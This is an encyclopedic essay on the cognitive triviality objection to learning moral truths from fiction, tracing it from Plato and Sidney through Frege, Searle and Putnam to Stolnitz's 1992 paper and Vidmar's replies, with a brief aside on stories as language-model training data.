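# The cognitive triviality objection to learning moral truths from fiction

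## What the objection says

The cognitive triviality objection is an argument in the philosophy of literature against the belief that people learn moral truths from novels, plays and other fiction. That belief is one form of literary cognitivism, the view that literature can give readers knowledge or understanding of the real world, and that this is part of its value. The opposing view, anti-cognitivism, is less popular. Hepola (2014), in *The Reality of Fictional Characters and the Cognitive Value of Literature*, writes that the belief that readers learn about real life from great books, such as Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, is among the most widely shared in the humanities.

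In that novel Elizabeth Bennet comes to dislike Mr Darcy, who has slighted her at a dance, and believes a false story about him from Mr Wickham, who has charmed her. Darcy corrects her in a letter. Ewin (2009), in *Pride, Prejudice and Shyness*, points out that Elizabeth's own pride drives much of the plot, and that she admits as much, although schoolchildren learn that Darcy stands for pride and Elizabeth for prejudice. She had been proud of her judgment of people. A reader might therefore finish the book believing that pride in one's own judgment makes a person unjust to others. This belief is a lesson, meaning a general moral claim about the real world that a reader draws from a story.

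Most philosophers think a true belief can fall short of knowledge, so a reader who comes to believe a true lesson from fiction may still not know it. A horoscope may happen to be right, as Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning from Fiction*, and someone who believes it then has a true belief only by luck. That belief lacks warrant, which is whatever makes a true belief knowledge rather than a lucky guess. Philosophers once thought warrant came from having good grounds, but many now think it depends on whether a reliable process produced the belief. A reliable process sometimes goes wrong, but when it produces a true belief, the belief is not true by accident.

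In *Cognitivism and the Arts*, Gibson (2008) compares a T-shirt that says golfers make better lovers with a scientific study that reaches the same conclusion. The slogan could be correct, but only the study gives anyone a reason to believe it. Anti-cognitivists suspect that a novel, taken as a source of moral truths, is much more like the T-shirt.

### Three claims

The objection takes its name from Jerome Stolnitz's 1992 paper "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art". It combines three claims that are easy to confuse: that fiction asserts nothing, that its lessons are banal, and that nothing in a made-up story tests whether those lessons are true.

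To assert something is to claim that it is the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that the speaker takes on a commitment by explicitly presenting a proposition as true, which is why listeners can hold the speaker to account if it turns out false. People also utter many sentences without asserting them. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished judging a thought to be true from merely entertaining it. In the encyclopedia's example of this distinction, someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is raining.

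For the anti-cognitivist, a novel is like that "if" clause from beginning to end. Austen wrote that Darcy slighted Elizabeth, and nobody could accuse her of lying, because she and her readers understood that she was telling a story. There are exceptions. Victor Hugo meant much of what he wrote about the cathedral in *Notre-Dame de Paris* as information, and Currie and colleagues note that it influenced later restorations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) records that the philosopher John Searle, who thought that storytellers only pretend to assert, conceded that Tolstoy seems to be in earnest in the opening lines of *Anna Karenina*. But the anti-cognitivist can concede these passages without losing much, because the lessons that readers prize mostly come from the story as a whole, and the author usually hasn't stated them anywhere.

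A different complaint is that the lessons of fiction are banal. When people state the message of a great work, it is often a platitude. In the film *The Third Man*, a writer discovers that an old friend has been selling adulterated penicillin. Currie and colleagues put the message as advice not to support our friends when they do evil things, which few viewers need to be told. *Literature and Truth* (Vidmar 2019) quotes Stolnitz's verdict that the truths people find in art are for the most part "distinctly banal". This charge depends on the audience, though, because a fourteen-year-old may not yet know what seems obvious at fifty.

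Fiction also seems unable to test moral claims. Austen decided that Elizabeth would be wrong about Darcy. She could have written a book in which an equally proud Elizabeth was right about him, and the world outside the book would have been the same. Gibson describes this as a lack of tools of inquiry, because historians and scientists offer evidence and argument for what they say, and novelists generally do not. It is hard to see how imaginary people could confirm a moral theory, since imaginary observations cannot confirm a scientific one.

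Currie and colleagues, who raise that comparison, don't think it settles the matter. Planners imagine how a plan might fail because they can't wait to see whether it does. The 1964 film *Fail Safe* depicts an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. If the film-makers had represented the controls on the bombers fairly, viewers would have had some reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had supposed. It is now widely accepted that the film-makers got the controls wrong. I would add that a viewer without outside knowledge could not have learned this from the film.

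None of the three claims follows from the others. In *Literary Cognitivism*, Harold considers a lesson that readers might learn from William Styron's *The Confessions of Nat Turner*, a 1967 novel about an 1831 slave rebellion in Virginia. The lesson is that even acts of kindness can be cruel in the context of slavery. Many readers will never have thought of that, so it isn't banal. But it is still untested, because Styron invented a good deal and the surviving evidence about the rebellion is thin and comes from slaveholders. The lesson of *The Third Man*, by contrast, is banal and true, and viewers had ample warrant for it before they saw the film.

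Assertion and warrant can also occur without each other. The T-shirt slogan is an assertion without support. Currie and colleagues illustrate warrant without assertion with the example of someone who sees a friend leave the house with an umbrella and concludes that it is raining, although the friend has asserted nothing. Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* may work the same way for a reader who didn't know that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason. Mantel was probably not trying to inform anyone of this, but historical novelists generally keep to the major recorded events, so the reader's new belief is reasonable.

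A cognitivist who answers one charge must therefore still answer the others, and the charges are stronger in combination. If readers already knew the lesson, the story did not teach it to them. If they didn't, they need a reason to believe it, and invented events seem to be a poor one. They might take the author's word for it, but they can't if the author has asserted nothing. Even if she had, many philosophers think it is too passive to adopt a moral view simply because someone else holds it. The weakest step in this reasoning is probably the one from "already knew it" to "learned nothing", because people forget or ignore things they know, and a vivid reminder can change what they do.

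### From the story to the world

"Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is a correct quiz answer but false as a statement about London's past inhabitants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one promising explanation, that the quiz answer is short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". Anyone can check the longer sentence by reading the stories.

The same goes for "In *Pride and Prejudice*, pride in her own judgment makes Elizabeth unjust to Darcy". Austen's text is enough evidence for that claim. To get the lesson, a reader drops the opening phrase and replaces the names with "people". The text is then no longer enough, because the sentence is no longer only about Elizabeth's case.

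Readers do learn truths about the real world from fiction, and no serious anti-cognitivist denies this, but much of what they learn is incidental to the work. In Gibson's *Literature and Knowledge* (2009), a classics student reads Plato's *Symposium*, a dialogue about love, and reports having learned a considerable amount of Attic Greek and some fine metaphors for drunkenness. The student has missed the point of the assignment. People can also learn about the climate from a sample of ice, so learning from something is not enough to support a cognitivist theory of it. Gibson concludes that a defender of literary cognitivism must show that the insight is part of the work's content, and he calls this the textual constraint. Boleyn's execution is an incidental fact that a reader can learn from Mantel's novel. Mantel's portrait of Boleyn as a malign woman is much more central to the novel, but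 there the historical record is equivocal and Mantel is speculating, so a reader who believes the portrait has much weaker grounds for doing so.

It is often unclear what moral lessons a work contains. A theme is a subject that a work develops, such as pride or forgiveness. A thesis is a claim about a theme that can be true or false. Harold illustrates the difference with Nabokov's *Lolita*, where self-delusion is a theme, while "self-delusion is a necessary part of human relationships" would be a thesis. An attentive reader can find themes on the page, but someone usually has to formulate the theses. Gibson describes a reader who turns the portrayal of jealousy in *Othello* into the claim that jealousy can destroy what we hold most dear. He argues that this reader has already taken one step away from the play and takes another by asking whether the claim is true. Peter Lamarque and Stein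 Haugom Olsen went further in 1994 with their no-truth theory, according to which neither being true nor teaching truths is part of what makes a work good as literature.

Readers can also disagree about which thesis to extract from a story. Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* can be read as either a ghost story or the story of a governess losing her mind. Harold observes that the lesson of the first reading is about love and courage defeating supernatural forces, while the lesson of the second is about repressed desire and isolation causing mental illness. A reader can't learn both lessons from the same events.

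Still, readers do not always invent the thesis they draw from a work's theme. In Ibsen's *An Enemy of the People*, one man follows his conscience against a hostile majority. The characters contradict one another, but the best explanation of why Ibsen built the play as he did may well be that he wanted to warn against the herd instinct. Currie and colleagues think that such an explanation is enough to credit an author with advocating a position, even if the author never states it outright. That seems right, and it makes the textual constraint easier to meet than the *Othello* example suggests, but it does not show that Ibsen's position is correct.

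All of this concerns knowledge that a person could state in a sentence. Harold calls those who think literature provides such knowledge strong cognitivists. Weak cognitivists think it provides knowledge of another kind, such as a sense of what an experience is like or a new way of looking at familiar things. The objection is most damaging to the strong version. The weak version is easier to believe, but Harold warns that the more broadly its defenders define knowledge, the less they claim. The weak version also has a problem with warrant. Critics of Styron's novel, for example, feared that white readers would come away wrongly convinced that they understood what it had been like to be enslaved.

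### The other cognitivism

Philosophers also use "cognitivism" for a view in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. On this view, moral claims express beliefs, which are true or false. Anti-cognitivism about literature does not imply doubt about morality in general, since a person can accept metaethical cognitivism and be sure that cruelty is wrong while denying that anyone learns it from novels.

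The two debates do affect each other. Shum (2017) argues in *Partial Evidence* that any case for moral knowledge from literature already depends on some view, independent of literature, of what morality is. Expressivists, for example, think that a moral claim expresses an attitude more like a plan or a desire than a belief. If they are right, then strictly speaking neither novels nor anything else can give us moral knowledge. Harold doesn't think this defeats literary cognitivism, because expressivists have accounts of how attitudes can get better or worse, and reading might improve our attitudes. The objection would then need restating. It is not obvious that attitudes need evidence, and a reader who has always agreed that slavery was cruel may come to care about it more, which is hardly trivial. But the sceptic can ask what makes the change an improvement, given that sentimental and bigoted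 books change attitudes too.

Particularists accept moral truths but think they concern only particular acts and situations. On their view, the reader of Styron can learn that these acts of kindness, in this institution, are cruel, but not that kindness in the context of slavery can be cruel. The charge of banality is then much weaker, since platitudes are general and the reader has not learned a generality. But it is, if anything, harder to apply the lesson to the real world where the acts are invented, because the reader has judged something nobody did and has no general rule that extends the judgment to a real case.

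Harold also discusses fictionalists, who think moral talk is a kind of make-believe. For them, "torture is wrong" has much the same status as a claim about Sherlock Holmes's address, so they have no gap between fiction and morality to explain. But few people will want to accept fictionalism just to defend the moral value of novels.

### Stories as training data

A related question arises for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation more likely. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts or conversations. A training signal is anything in the data that pushes the model towards one behaviour and away from another. Someone who wants a model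 to behave well might want stories in the data because a story describes a situation, a choice and its consequences in order and in detail, which a rule such as "be honest" does not.

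## Before 1992: how the idea that fiction asserts nothing arose

Stolnitz gave the objection its name, but most of its parts are much older. Plato complained that poets don't know what they are talking about. The claim that storytellers assert nothing, which anti-cognitivists now use against literature, began as a defence of poets against this kind of attack.

### Plato's charges and Aristotle's answer

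In Plato's dialogue *Ion*, Socrates questions Ion, who recites Homer for a living and thinks this makes him an authority on what Homer describes. Socrates asks whether Ion or a charioteer would better judge Homer's lines about driving a chariot, and Ion concedes that the charioteer would. By the end, Ion can only claim that Homer taught him to be the best general in Greece. Socrates concludes that poets and their performers work by divine inspiration rather than knowledge.

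Book X of the *Republic*, from about 375 BCE, is harsher. Gracyk's *The Cognitive Dimension* reprints passages in which Socrates says that anyone can "make" the sun, the earth and all the animals by carrying a mirror around. A painter who knows nothing about carpentry can paint a carpenter well enough to fool children from a distance. He says poets do the same with words, and that rhythm and music hide how little they know.

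Socrates also charges that poetry strengthens the wrong part of the soul. A straight stick looks bent in water, and people correct the mistake by measuring. He says that the reasoning part of the soul makes this correction, and that poetry appeals to the part that goes by appearances. He adds that people who weep along with tragic heroes indulge a grief they would be ashamed to show in their own lives, and so find their own grief harder to control. This charge is about poetry's effect on its audience, so it would apply even if nobody believed what the poem said.

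The argument about expertise is convincing for carpentry and generalship. It is weaker for pride or jealousy, because it isn't obvious that any specialist knows more about them than an observant poet. Plato thought philosophers knew more, but a reader who doubts that has less reason to dismiss Homer.

Plato's pupil Aristotle answered in the *Poetics* that poetry is about universals. A historian reports what the Athenian general Alcibiades did, while a poet shows what a certain sort of person would probably or necessarily do. Aristotle therefore called poetry more philosophical than history. On this view, it matters whether a woman as proud of her judgment as Elizabeth Bennet would be likely to misjudge Darcy, and it doesn't matter that Austen made her up.

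But Aristotle also advised poets to prefer a convincing impossibility to an unconvincing possibility, which suggests that the audience decides what counts as likely. An audience with false beliefs about women or slaves will find false portrayals of them convincing. If its beliefs are true, it may recognise the universal only because it already knew it, which leaves the poem open to the charge of banality.

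### Sidney's poet, who cannot lie

The English poet Philip Sidney tried to clear poets of lying in *The Defence of Poesy*, published in 1595 after his death. By poetry he meant invented stories in prose as well as verse. In the Poetry Foundation's text, titled *Essay on Poetic Theory*, he answers the charge that poetry is "the mother of lies" by defining a lie as affirming that something false is true. Astronomers, doctors and historians can hardly avoid lying because they affirm things all the time, but the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lies". He adds that even a child at a play who sees "Thebes" written on an old door doesn't believe the door is Thebes, and that nobody accuses chess players of lying when they call a piece of wood a bishop.

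Sidney's definition of lying is too broad because it includes a doctor's honest mistake. His defence still works if lying requires asserting what one believes to be false, since a poet who asserts nothing cannot do that.

But Sidney's defence also implies that poets cannot give testimony, which is how people learn much of what they know. A historian who writes that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason gives readers her word, and her testimony is worth having because they can blame her if she made it up. Sidney's poet cannot lie because he affirms nothing, so readers have no word of his to rely on. Gracyk asks what cognitive benefit is left if art does not aim to convey truth, and points out that Plato worried especially about children, who may not realise that the poet isn't affirming anything.

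Sidney still claimed that poetry nearly equals philosophy in teaching virtue and surpasses it in moving people to act. The poet, he wrote, tells us "what should or should not be", and readers can use the story as a basis for useful thoughts of their own. But a poet who tells readers what should be seems to be making a moral claim, and so affirming something after all. And if readers do the thinking themselves, it is no longer clear that the poet is teaching them.

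One of Sidney's examples comes from the Bible. King David has taken another man's wife and arranged the man's death. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who stole a poor man's only lamb. David is furious and says the thief deserves to die, and Nathan replies that David is the man. Sidney says nobody would call Nathan a liar. But David seems to have taken the story for a report of a real crime, which makes it an odd example of a tale that no one takes for true. David also already knew that robbing the poor is wrong. He needed to see that he had done something similar, and Nathan told him so outright.

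Sidney conceded that poetry, when people abuse it, can do "more hurt than any other army of words". So he agreed with Plato that stories can make people worse without affirming anything. But he argued that abuse is no argument against proper use, since people can also use medical knowledge to poison. That is fair, but readers then need a way to tell good poetry from harmful poetry, and they can't judge by a poem's power to move them, because both kinds have it.

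### Frege and the question of truth

Gibson traces the modern form of the idea to Frege's 1892 essay "On Sense and Reference". A name's reference is the thing it stands for, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. "Odysseus" has a sense but presumably no reference, so on Frege's theory a sentence about Odysseus expresses a thought that is neither true nor false.

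Frege remarked that people listening to an epic poem care about the sense of its sentences and the images and feelings these arouse. If they asked whether the poem was true, he said, they would give up "aesthetic delight for the attitude of scientific investigation".

Unlike Sidney, who described what poets do, Frege described what audiences want, and he gave little argument for his description. People can enjoy a poem and also wonder whether it is right about war. His technical point doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns empty names. The lesson that pride in one's own judgment makes people unjust contains no names, so the theory allows it to be true. Gibson thinks the picture of literature as pure sense has aged badly and may not have been Frege's considered view, although he finds the same general attitude in later philosophy.

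### Searle's four rules

Sidney had said that poets affirm nothing without explaining what they do instead. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, supplied a theory. He compared a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan, about officials rejecting a plan of President Nixon's, with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a young lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. The words are almost all literal in both passages. But Shanahan is making assertions, and four rules bind anyone who does that:

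1. She commits herself to the truth of what she writes.
2. She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it.
3. It must not be obviously true already to both her and her readers.
4. She commits herself to believing it.

If Shanahan breaks one of these four rules, readers can complain that her report is false, unsupported, pointless or a lie. None of the rules applies to Murdoch, so these complaints make no sense against her. She doesn't need evidence that the lieutenant existed, and she isn't insincere if she never believed he did.

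Searle concluded that Murdoch pretends to assert without trying to deceive anyone, as someone playing charades pretends to be Nixon. On his account, authors and readers share conventions that suspend the usual rules of assertion without changing what the words mean. The author's intention makes a text fiction, not any feature of the wording, so the same paragraph could be a news report or the start of a novel.

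The suspension is often only partial, and Searle tests what an author remains committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch made no mistake if no such lieutenant existed, but Conan Doyle blundered if Sherlock Holmes walks from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route. Searle holds that the real assertion he found at the start of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, belongs to the novel but not to the story.

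Readers can't always recognise such assertions by their form. *Pride and Prejudice* also opens with a generalisation, that a rich single man must want a wife, but Austen is being ironic. Mikkonen (2009) reports in *Assertions in Literary Fiction* that Olsen used this sentence in 1985 to argue that readers must interpret such remarks further before crediting the author with any view.

Searle thus only partly supports the view that novelists assert nothing. He said that almost any important work of fiction conveys a "message", which he called a serious speech act that the text conveys but does not contain. He admitted that there was no general theory of how an author gets from pretended assertions to a serious one. This is a large gap, because the lessons that readers prize are mostly messages of this kind.

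Even with such a theory, a cognitivist would have to show that literary messages can follow the four rules, which apply again if the message is an assertion. Under two of these rules, the author should have evidence for the message, and it should not be something everybody knows. The objections that literary messages lack warrant and are banal amount to charges that they break these two rules. Searle didn't discuss whether novelists can follow them.

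Other philosophers deny that storytellers are pretending, and regard storytelling as a speech act in its own right, like asserting or promising. Searle objected that the type of speech act depends on the meaning of the sentence, so words would need a second set of meanings in novels. That seems too quick, since "You will leave at noon" can be a prediction or an order without any word changing its meaning. *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends the separate speech act against arguments that Stefano Predelli derives from Searle. Lamarque and Olsen's later account gives the reader a larger role. In their account, readers adopt a "fictive stance", imagining what an author says without taking it as asserted. On all these accounts, Murdoch doesn't assert that the lieutenant was in his garden, but they don't settle the dispute over her message.

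### Implied truths, themes and theses

Philosophers were arguing about such messages well before Searle. Monroe Beardsley's *Aesthetics* (1958) was central to the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley’s Aesthetics* credits him with paying close attention to both analytic philosophy and what critics say about art, and critics constantly discuss what works mean. Beardsley separated themes, such as the futility of war, from theses, such as "War is always futile".

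He also divided the sentences of a story into Reports, which tell what happens, and Reflections, in which the narrator generalises. His examples of Reflections include the morals of Aesop's fables and Tolstoy's philosophy of history in *War and Peace*. Mikkonen notes that Beardsley doubted that authors really assert the Reflections while only pretending to assert the Reports. Beardsley argued that if the author were making real assertions in the work, the author would have to be its speaker, and then everything true of the speaker would be true of the author.

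Another of his examples shows why that would be absurd. Chaucer's Pardoner preaches that greed is the root of evil, and boasts to his fellow pilgrims that he preaches it to get money. Chaucer may well have agreed about greed, but he was not confessing to fraud when he wrote the boast.

Still, people can make their own points while speaking as someone else, as a ventriloquist does. Mikkonen similarly replies that one sentence can be both a character's claim about the fictional world and the author's claim about the real one. Dostoevsky, who had been a convict in Siberia, gave his thoughts on prisons and punishment to the invented narrator of *The House of the Dead*, and readers generally recognise them as his own. Mikkonen also points to novels such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, which readers don't properly understand if they miss the thesis.

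Hospers (1960), in *Implied truths in literature*, defended the idea that literature can imply truths that nobody in the book states. This is closer to the everyday sense of implication, in which a host who mentions the time of the last train implies that the guests should go. It can't be logical implication, because nothing about real people follows logically from sentences about invented ones. For example, Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food, but every competent reader sees that Swift is condemning the way the poor are treated.

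This helps with Gibson's demand that the insight be part of the work, since what a speaker implies is part of what the speaker communicates. But guests can usually tell what their host means from his tone and the hour, and readers of a novel often have far fewer clues. Implying something also doesn't support it, so the host may still be wrong about the train.

### Putnam on Céline

That last difficulty is the main subject of "Literature, Science, and Reflection", a 1976 essay by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam did not dismiss literature, and in the book that reprints the essay he rejects the idea that only the scientific method yields knowledge. The essay's example is Louis-Ferdinand Céline's *Journey to the End of the Night* (1932), whose narrator meets cowardice and cruelty almost everywhere, from the trenches of the First World War to the poor suburbs of Paris.

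Putnam argued that a reader of a novel by Céline does not learn that love doesn't exist or that all human beings are hateful. He was sure these claims are false, but he thought the reader would not learn them from the novel even if they were true. The reader learns how the world looks to someone who is certain of them, and how anyone could come to believe them. Putnam called this knowledge of a possibility. The novel gives the reader a hypothesis but does not show whether it is correct.

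This argument is a stronger case against learning truths from fiction than Sidney's or Searle's, because it doesn't depend on whether the author asserts anything. Even if Céline had sworn to every gloomy generalisation, readers would have known that he believed them but had little reason to agree. Mikkonen cites Putnam for what he calls the no-warrant objection. He argues throughout his paper that fiction does contain assertions, but he concedes that literary fictions do not warrant belief.

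Putnam may have been too generous in thinking that the reader also sees how plausible the hypothesis is. A gifted writer like Céline, who went on to publish antisemitic pamphlets, can make a bad hypothesis look much better than it is.

The example is also too easy, because "All human beings are hateful" is partly a claim about how people behave, which readers can check against the people they know. More observation might not settle the lesson Harold considered from Styron's novel, that even acts of kindness can be cruel in the context of slavery. Thinking carefully through a case might settle it, even if the case is invented. Putnam himself held that novels help readers recreate moral perplexities in imagination, and he thought this mattered for moral reasoning. So his argument is stronger against treating novels as evidence about human nature than against treating them as an aid to moral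 thought.

Vidmar argues in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* that hypotheses bring cognitive benefits even before they are tested. Nobody can test an idea that has never occurred to them. She also describes a disagreement about where the testing happens. David Novitz thought it happens outside reading, when readers try the hypothesis on the world and accept it only if it proves correct. David Davies thinks some of it happens during reading, because a story draws on knowledge of the world that readers have but have never put into words. Peter Kivy, whom Gibson quotes, counted testing as part of appreciating the book.

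## 1992: Stolnitz on why the lessons of art are trivial

Putnam thought that a reader of Céline gets a hypothesis but no reason to accept it. Sixteen years later, Stolnitz complained that most art leaves people with something they already knew.

Stolnitz published "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" in the *British Journal of Aesthetics*. The title covers all the arts, but his main examples are novels and plays. Vidmar, who answers him argument by argument, describes him as a leading defender of disinterestedness, the idea that people should attend to a work of art for its own sake rather than for any use they can make of it. On that view, a novel may be great even if it teaches nothing.

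Stolnitz also thought that the triviality of art's lessons helps explain why art has done so little to change societies. The explanation is weak, because a banal lesson can have large effects, as Nathan's story about the lamb had on King David.

### Truth without knowledge

Stolnitz starts with truths that hardly anyone disputes. Scientists have a fairly clear idea of how they arrive at theirs, such as the inverse square law, under which the gravitational pull between two bodies falls to a quarter when their distance doubles. He acknowledges that some philosophers reject the idea of a single scientific method, but thinks the fall in infant mortality far outweighs their doubts. Historians know from documents and artefacts that Caesar's assassins killed him in 44 BC. People learn that summer is warmer than winter by living, without any method. Even religion makes definite claims. A materialist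 will deny that man is the creature of God but will recognise this as a religious claim, and believers can say that they have it from revelation or from priests.

Art seems to have nothing comparable. People have no agreed method for reaching artistic truths, and they don't even argue about what the method is. Defenders of art often reply that its truths are special, and too delicate for science or history to capture. Stolnitz states this defence somewhat mockingly, in a sentence about truths "too tremulous" for the "grosser nets" of other inquiries. Harold quotes that sentence as Stolnitz's own complaint that artistic truths are vague, but in context Stolnitz is voicing his opponents' boast about them.

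Stolnitz answers the boast by observing that people speak of both scientific truth and scientific knowledge, and of both historical truth and historical knowledge. They also speak of artistic truth, but much less often of artistic knowledge. He adds that there are religious believers and people who think history is bunk, but nobody has heard of an "artistic believer". If art established truths and people accepted them, the result would be knowledge, and Stolnitz finds it odd that people so seldom call it that.

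Vidmar replies that "literary truth" refers to a truth's source, not to a special kind of truth. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher Noël Carroll: people learn all sorts of things from newspapers without having a concept of newspaper truth or calling themselves newspaper believers. Stolnitz himself says later in the paper that none of the truths in art are peculiar to art and that each belongs to some other sphere. So the observation about language only counts against those who think artists have access to truths of a special kind, as the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch seems to have thought.

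This agreement creates a difficulty for the cognitivist, though. If a novel's lesson is an ordinary psychological truth, it is fair to ask whether it meets the standards people apply to any other claim about human behavior.

Those standards may be lower than the talk of scientific method suggests. Stolnitz accepts that people know summer is warmer than winter, although nobody used a method to learn it, so the lack of a method can't be enough to disqualify art. But people know about summer because they have lived through several real ones, and it is hard to find anything in a novel that supports a belief the way those summers do.

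### What is left of *Pride and Prejudice*

Stolnitz tries to extract a truth from *Pride and Prejudice*. He begins with the statement that stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep apart two attractive people in Regency Hertfordshire. This is correct, but it only summarises what happens to Elizabeth and Darcy. So he removes the setting to get a claim about real people, "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart", which he calls "pitifully meager". Conolly and Haydar quote that phrase in *Literature, Knowledge, and Value* as an example of what they call the triviality objection.

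The general sentence has also lost its support. Austen's characters behave as they do because of the manners and morals around them, and because of the other characters, all of whom she invented. A slight at a dance matters so much in the novel partly because the neighbourhood's unmarried people meet at dances, and the general sentence leaves out that explanation when it leaves out Hertfordshire. Vidmar sums this up as a dilemma. The real world doesn't support the truth if it stays tied to the novel, but if it is general enough to stand without the novel, whatever value it has doesn't seem to come from the novel.

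Vidmar thinks Stolnitz picked the wrong lesson. On her reading, the novel helps readers understand how the two faults work. Prejudice blinds people to how things are, and pride keeps them from reflecting on their mistakes. This lesson is better than his because it describes a mechanism. It implies, for example, that proud people will hold on to a prejudice longer than humble people, which is at least worth thinking about. So the example is banal partly because Stolnitz stopped at a feeble paraphrase.

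Stolnitz also went from one couple to attractive people in general, skipping the claims in between. A reader could keep the story's manners as a condition and say that an early slight is hard to undo where young people meet only in company and a woman's income depends on whom she marries. That claim is general, because many real societies fit the description, and it keeps much of what makes the plot intelligible. The reader therefore has more options than the plot summary or platitude Stolnitz offers, but still has only an invented couple as evidence.

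Vidmar answers that by appealing to testimony. She treats the novelist as an informant who tells readers what she sees in the world, and she points out that many realist novelists did a lot of research. To meet the objection that someone who asserts nothing can't testify, Vidmar follows the epistemologist Jennifer Lackey, who argues that people learn from what speakers tell them and not from what speakers believe. In Lackey's best-known case, a teacher who privately rejects the theory of evolution teaches it accurately, and her pupils come to know it.

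The case doesn't quite fit novelists. The teacher doesn't believe what she tells the class, but she does assert it, and her school requires her to follow the syllabus. Vidmar admits that authors, unlike ordinary informants, have no obligation to tell the truth, so she puts part of the burden on readers. They should judge an author as they would any informant, by what they know of the world and of the genre. She thinks a glance is enough to see how differently the romance novelist Danielle Steel treats her subjects than Theodore Dreiser or Henry James does. Critics help readers by attacking novels whose psychology is shallow.

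But a reader who can tell that James is right about people must already know a lot about people. People who rely on what others tell them have the same difficulty, and they deal with it by checking an informant on matters they know and trusting her on the rest. Similarly, a reader who finds Austen accurate about embarrassment has some reason to trust her about how families arranged marriages. But the objection concerns moral lessons, and it is much less clear that accuracy about embarrassment makes her an authority on which faults deserve forgiveness.

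### All great men, most or some

Stolnitz uses Greek tragedy to argue that even a well-chosen general lesson leaves open how many people it covers. In plays by Sophocles, Ajax and Creon are powerful men who bring ruin on themselves, and readers often conclude that hubris, or overreaching pride, destroys great men. Stolnitz asks whether it destroys all great men or only some, and whether it must destroy them or only may. The plays don't settle either question. Calling a play "universal", he says, either begs the question or blurs it.

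Every way of filling in the missing word has a fault. If hubris destroys all great men, a single arrogant king who died old and contented refutes the lesson. If it destroys some, the lesson is true, but hardly anyone doubted it. "Most" would be informative, but someone would have to survey great men to establish it, which Sophocles didn't do. A reader can also try to make the lesson more exact by adding conditions, but it can then become too specific to be useful. Kauderer (2022), in *Two Requirements for a Theory of Cognitivism in Art*, illustrates this with the myth of Icarus, whose lesson would be that hubris may destroy a person who flies so close to the sun that the wax in his wings melts.

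Vidmar replies that literary works offer hypotheses. Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* is about an unhappily married woman who takes lovers and runs up debts. The novel describes what a woman in Emma Bovary's situation might do, not what every such wife will do, and a reader who keeps this in mind may later understand behaviour that would otherwise make no sense. Vidmar quotes the literary scholar Tzachi Zamir on what plays can contribute to thinking about duties to parents. Cordelia in *King Lear* can't tell her father that she loves him, and Racine's Hippolytus shows that kindness to a parent can be ruinous. Zamir thinks all such voices should inform a person's reasoning, but "None should simply be followed."

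This avoids false generalisations, but only by claiming that something "may" happen, and such claims are the most open to the charge of banality. Everyone knew before 1857 that unhappy wives may be unfaithful. Flaubert adds a detailed account of how this might come about through romantic reading, boredom and easy credit, and that account isn't banal. Whether people like Emma do behave this way is a separate question, and Vidmar agrees that readers have to bring the hypothesis to their own understanding of people.

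Her second reply is that the question is misplaced. Physicists study causes and laws, while novelists write about human action, which has no such regularities. Some unhappy wives have affairs and some don't, so there is a novel about Emma Bovary and another, by James, about Isabel Archer, who goes back to her bad husband. This is true, but the question still stands, because social scientists can't state exceptionless laws of marriage either, and they still estimate how often unhappy couples separate.

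A stronger reply uses an example from Stolnitz's own list of undisputed truths. "Summer is warmer than winter" doesn't specify how many days it covers either, and some days in January are warmer than some in July. People understand the sentence anyway, and know roughly how many exceptions to expect, because they have felt the weather. So people can know a truth that doesn't state an exact quantity. The problem of quantification is mostly a problem of evidence, because Sophocles's audience has no series of real great men to observe.

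### What readers already know

Stolnitz illustrates the banality of the lessons with a remark by the critic Adrian Poole, who wrote that the fate of Oedipus opens our eyes to the gaps between being, doing and understanding. In Sophocles's play, Oedipus discovers that the man he killed was his father and the woman he married is his mother. Stolnitz agrees that Oedipus acted without understanding and then came to understand, and adds, "So have we all, much of the time". He doubts that readers learn this from the play, since most will have already learned it from less dramatic troubles of their own.

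The charge drew many replies, including *On the Banality of Literary Truths* (1997), which defends the view that literary works exist to express propositions. Carroll later restated the charge, along with the complaint that art offers no evidence. Conolly and Haydar point out that critics constantly praise novels as insightful, and that "trivial insight" is a contradiction in terms. If Stolnitz is right, critics should either stop calling novels insightful or admit that they mean something else by the word. This shows how much ordinary criticism he would have to correct, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, because people can call something insightful when it isn't, as they do with horoscopes.

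Conolly and Haydar's more useful point is that cognitivism, as they defend it, values a work for displaying knowledge, not for teaching it to readers. On this version, it doesn't matter what readers already knew. They can admire how much Austen understood about vanity without learning anything new. But Stolnitz's point still applies to anyone who thinks that novels teach.

Vidmar thinks the complaint that readers "already know this" is really four different claims:

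1. Readers already know the truths that a work presents.
2. Readers could learn these truths in some other way.
3. The truths are so well known that they are trivial.
4. Readers must bring some knowledge to a work before they can gain anything from it.

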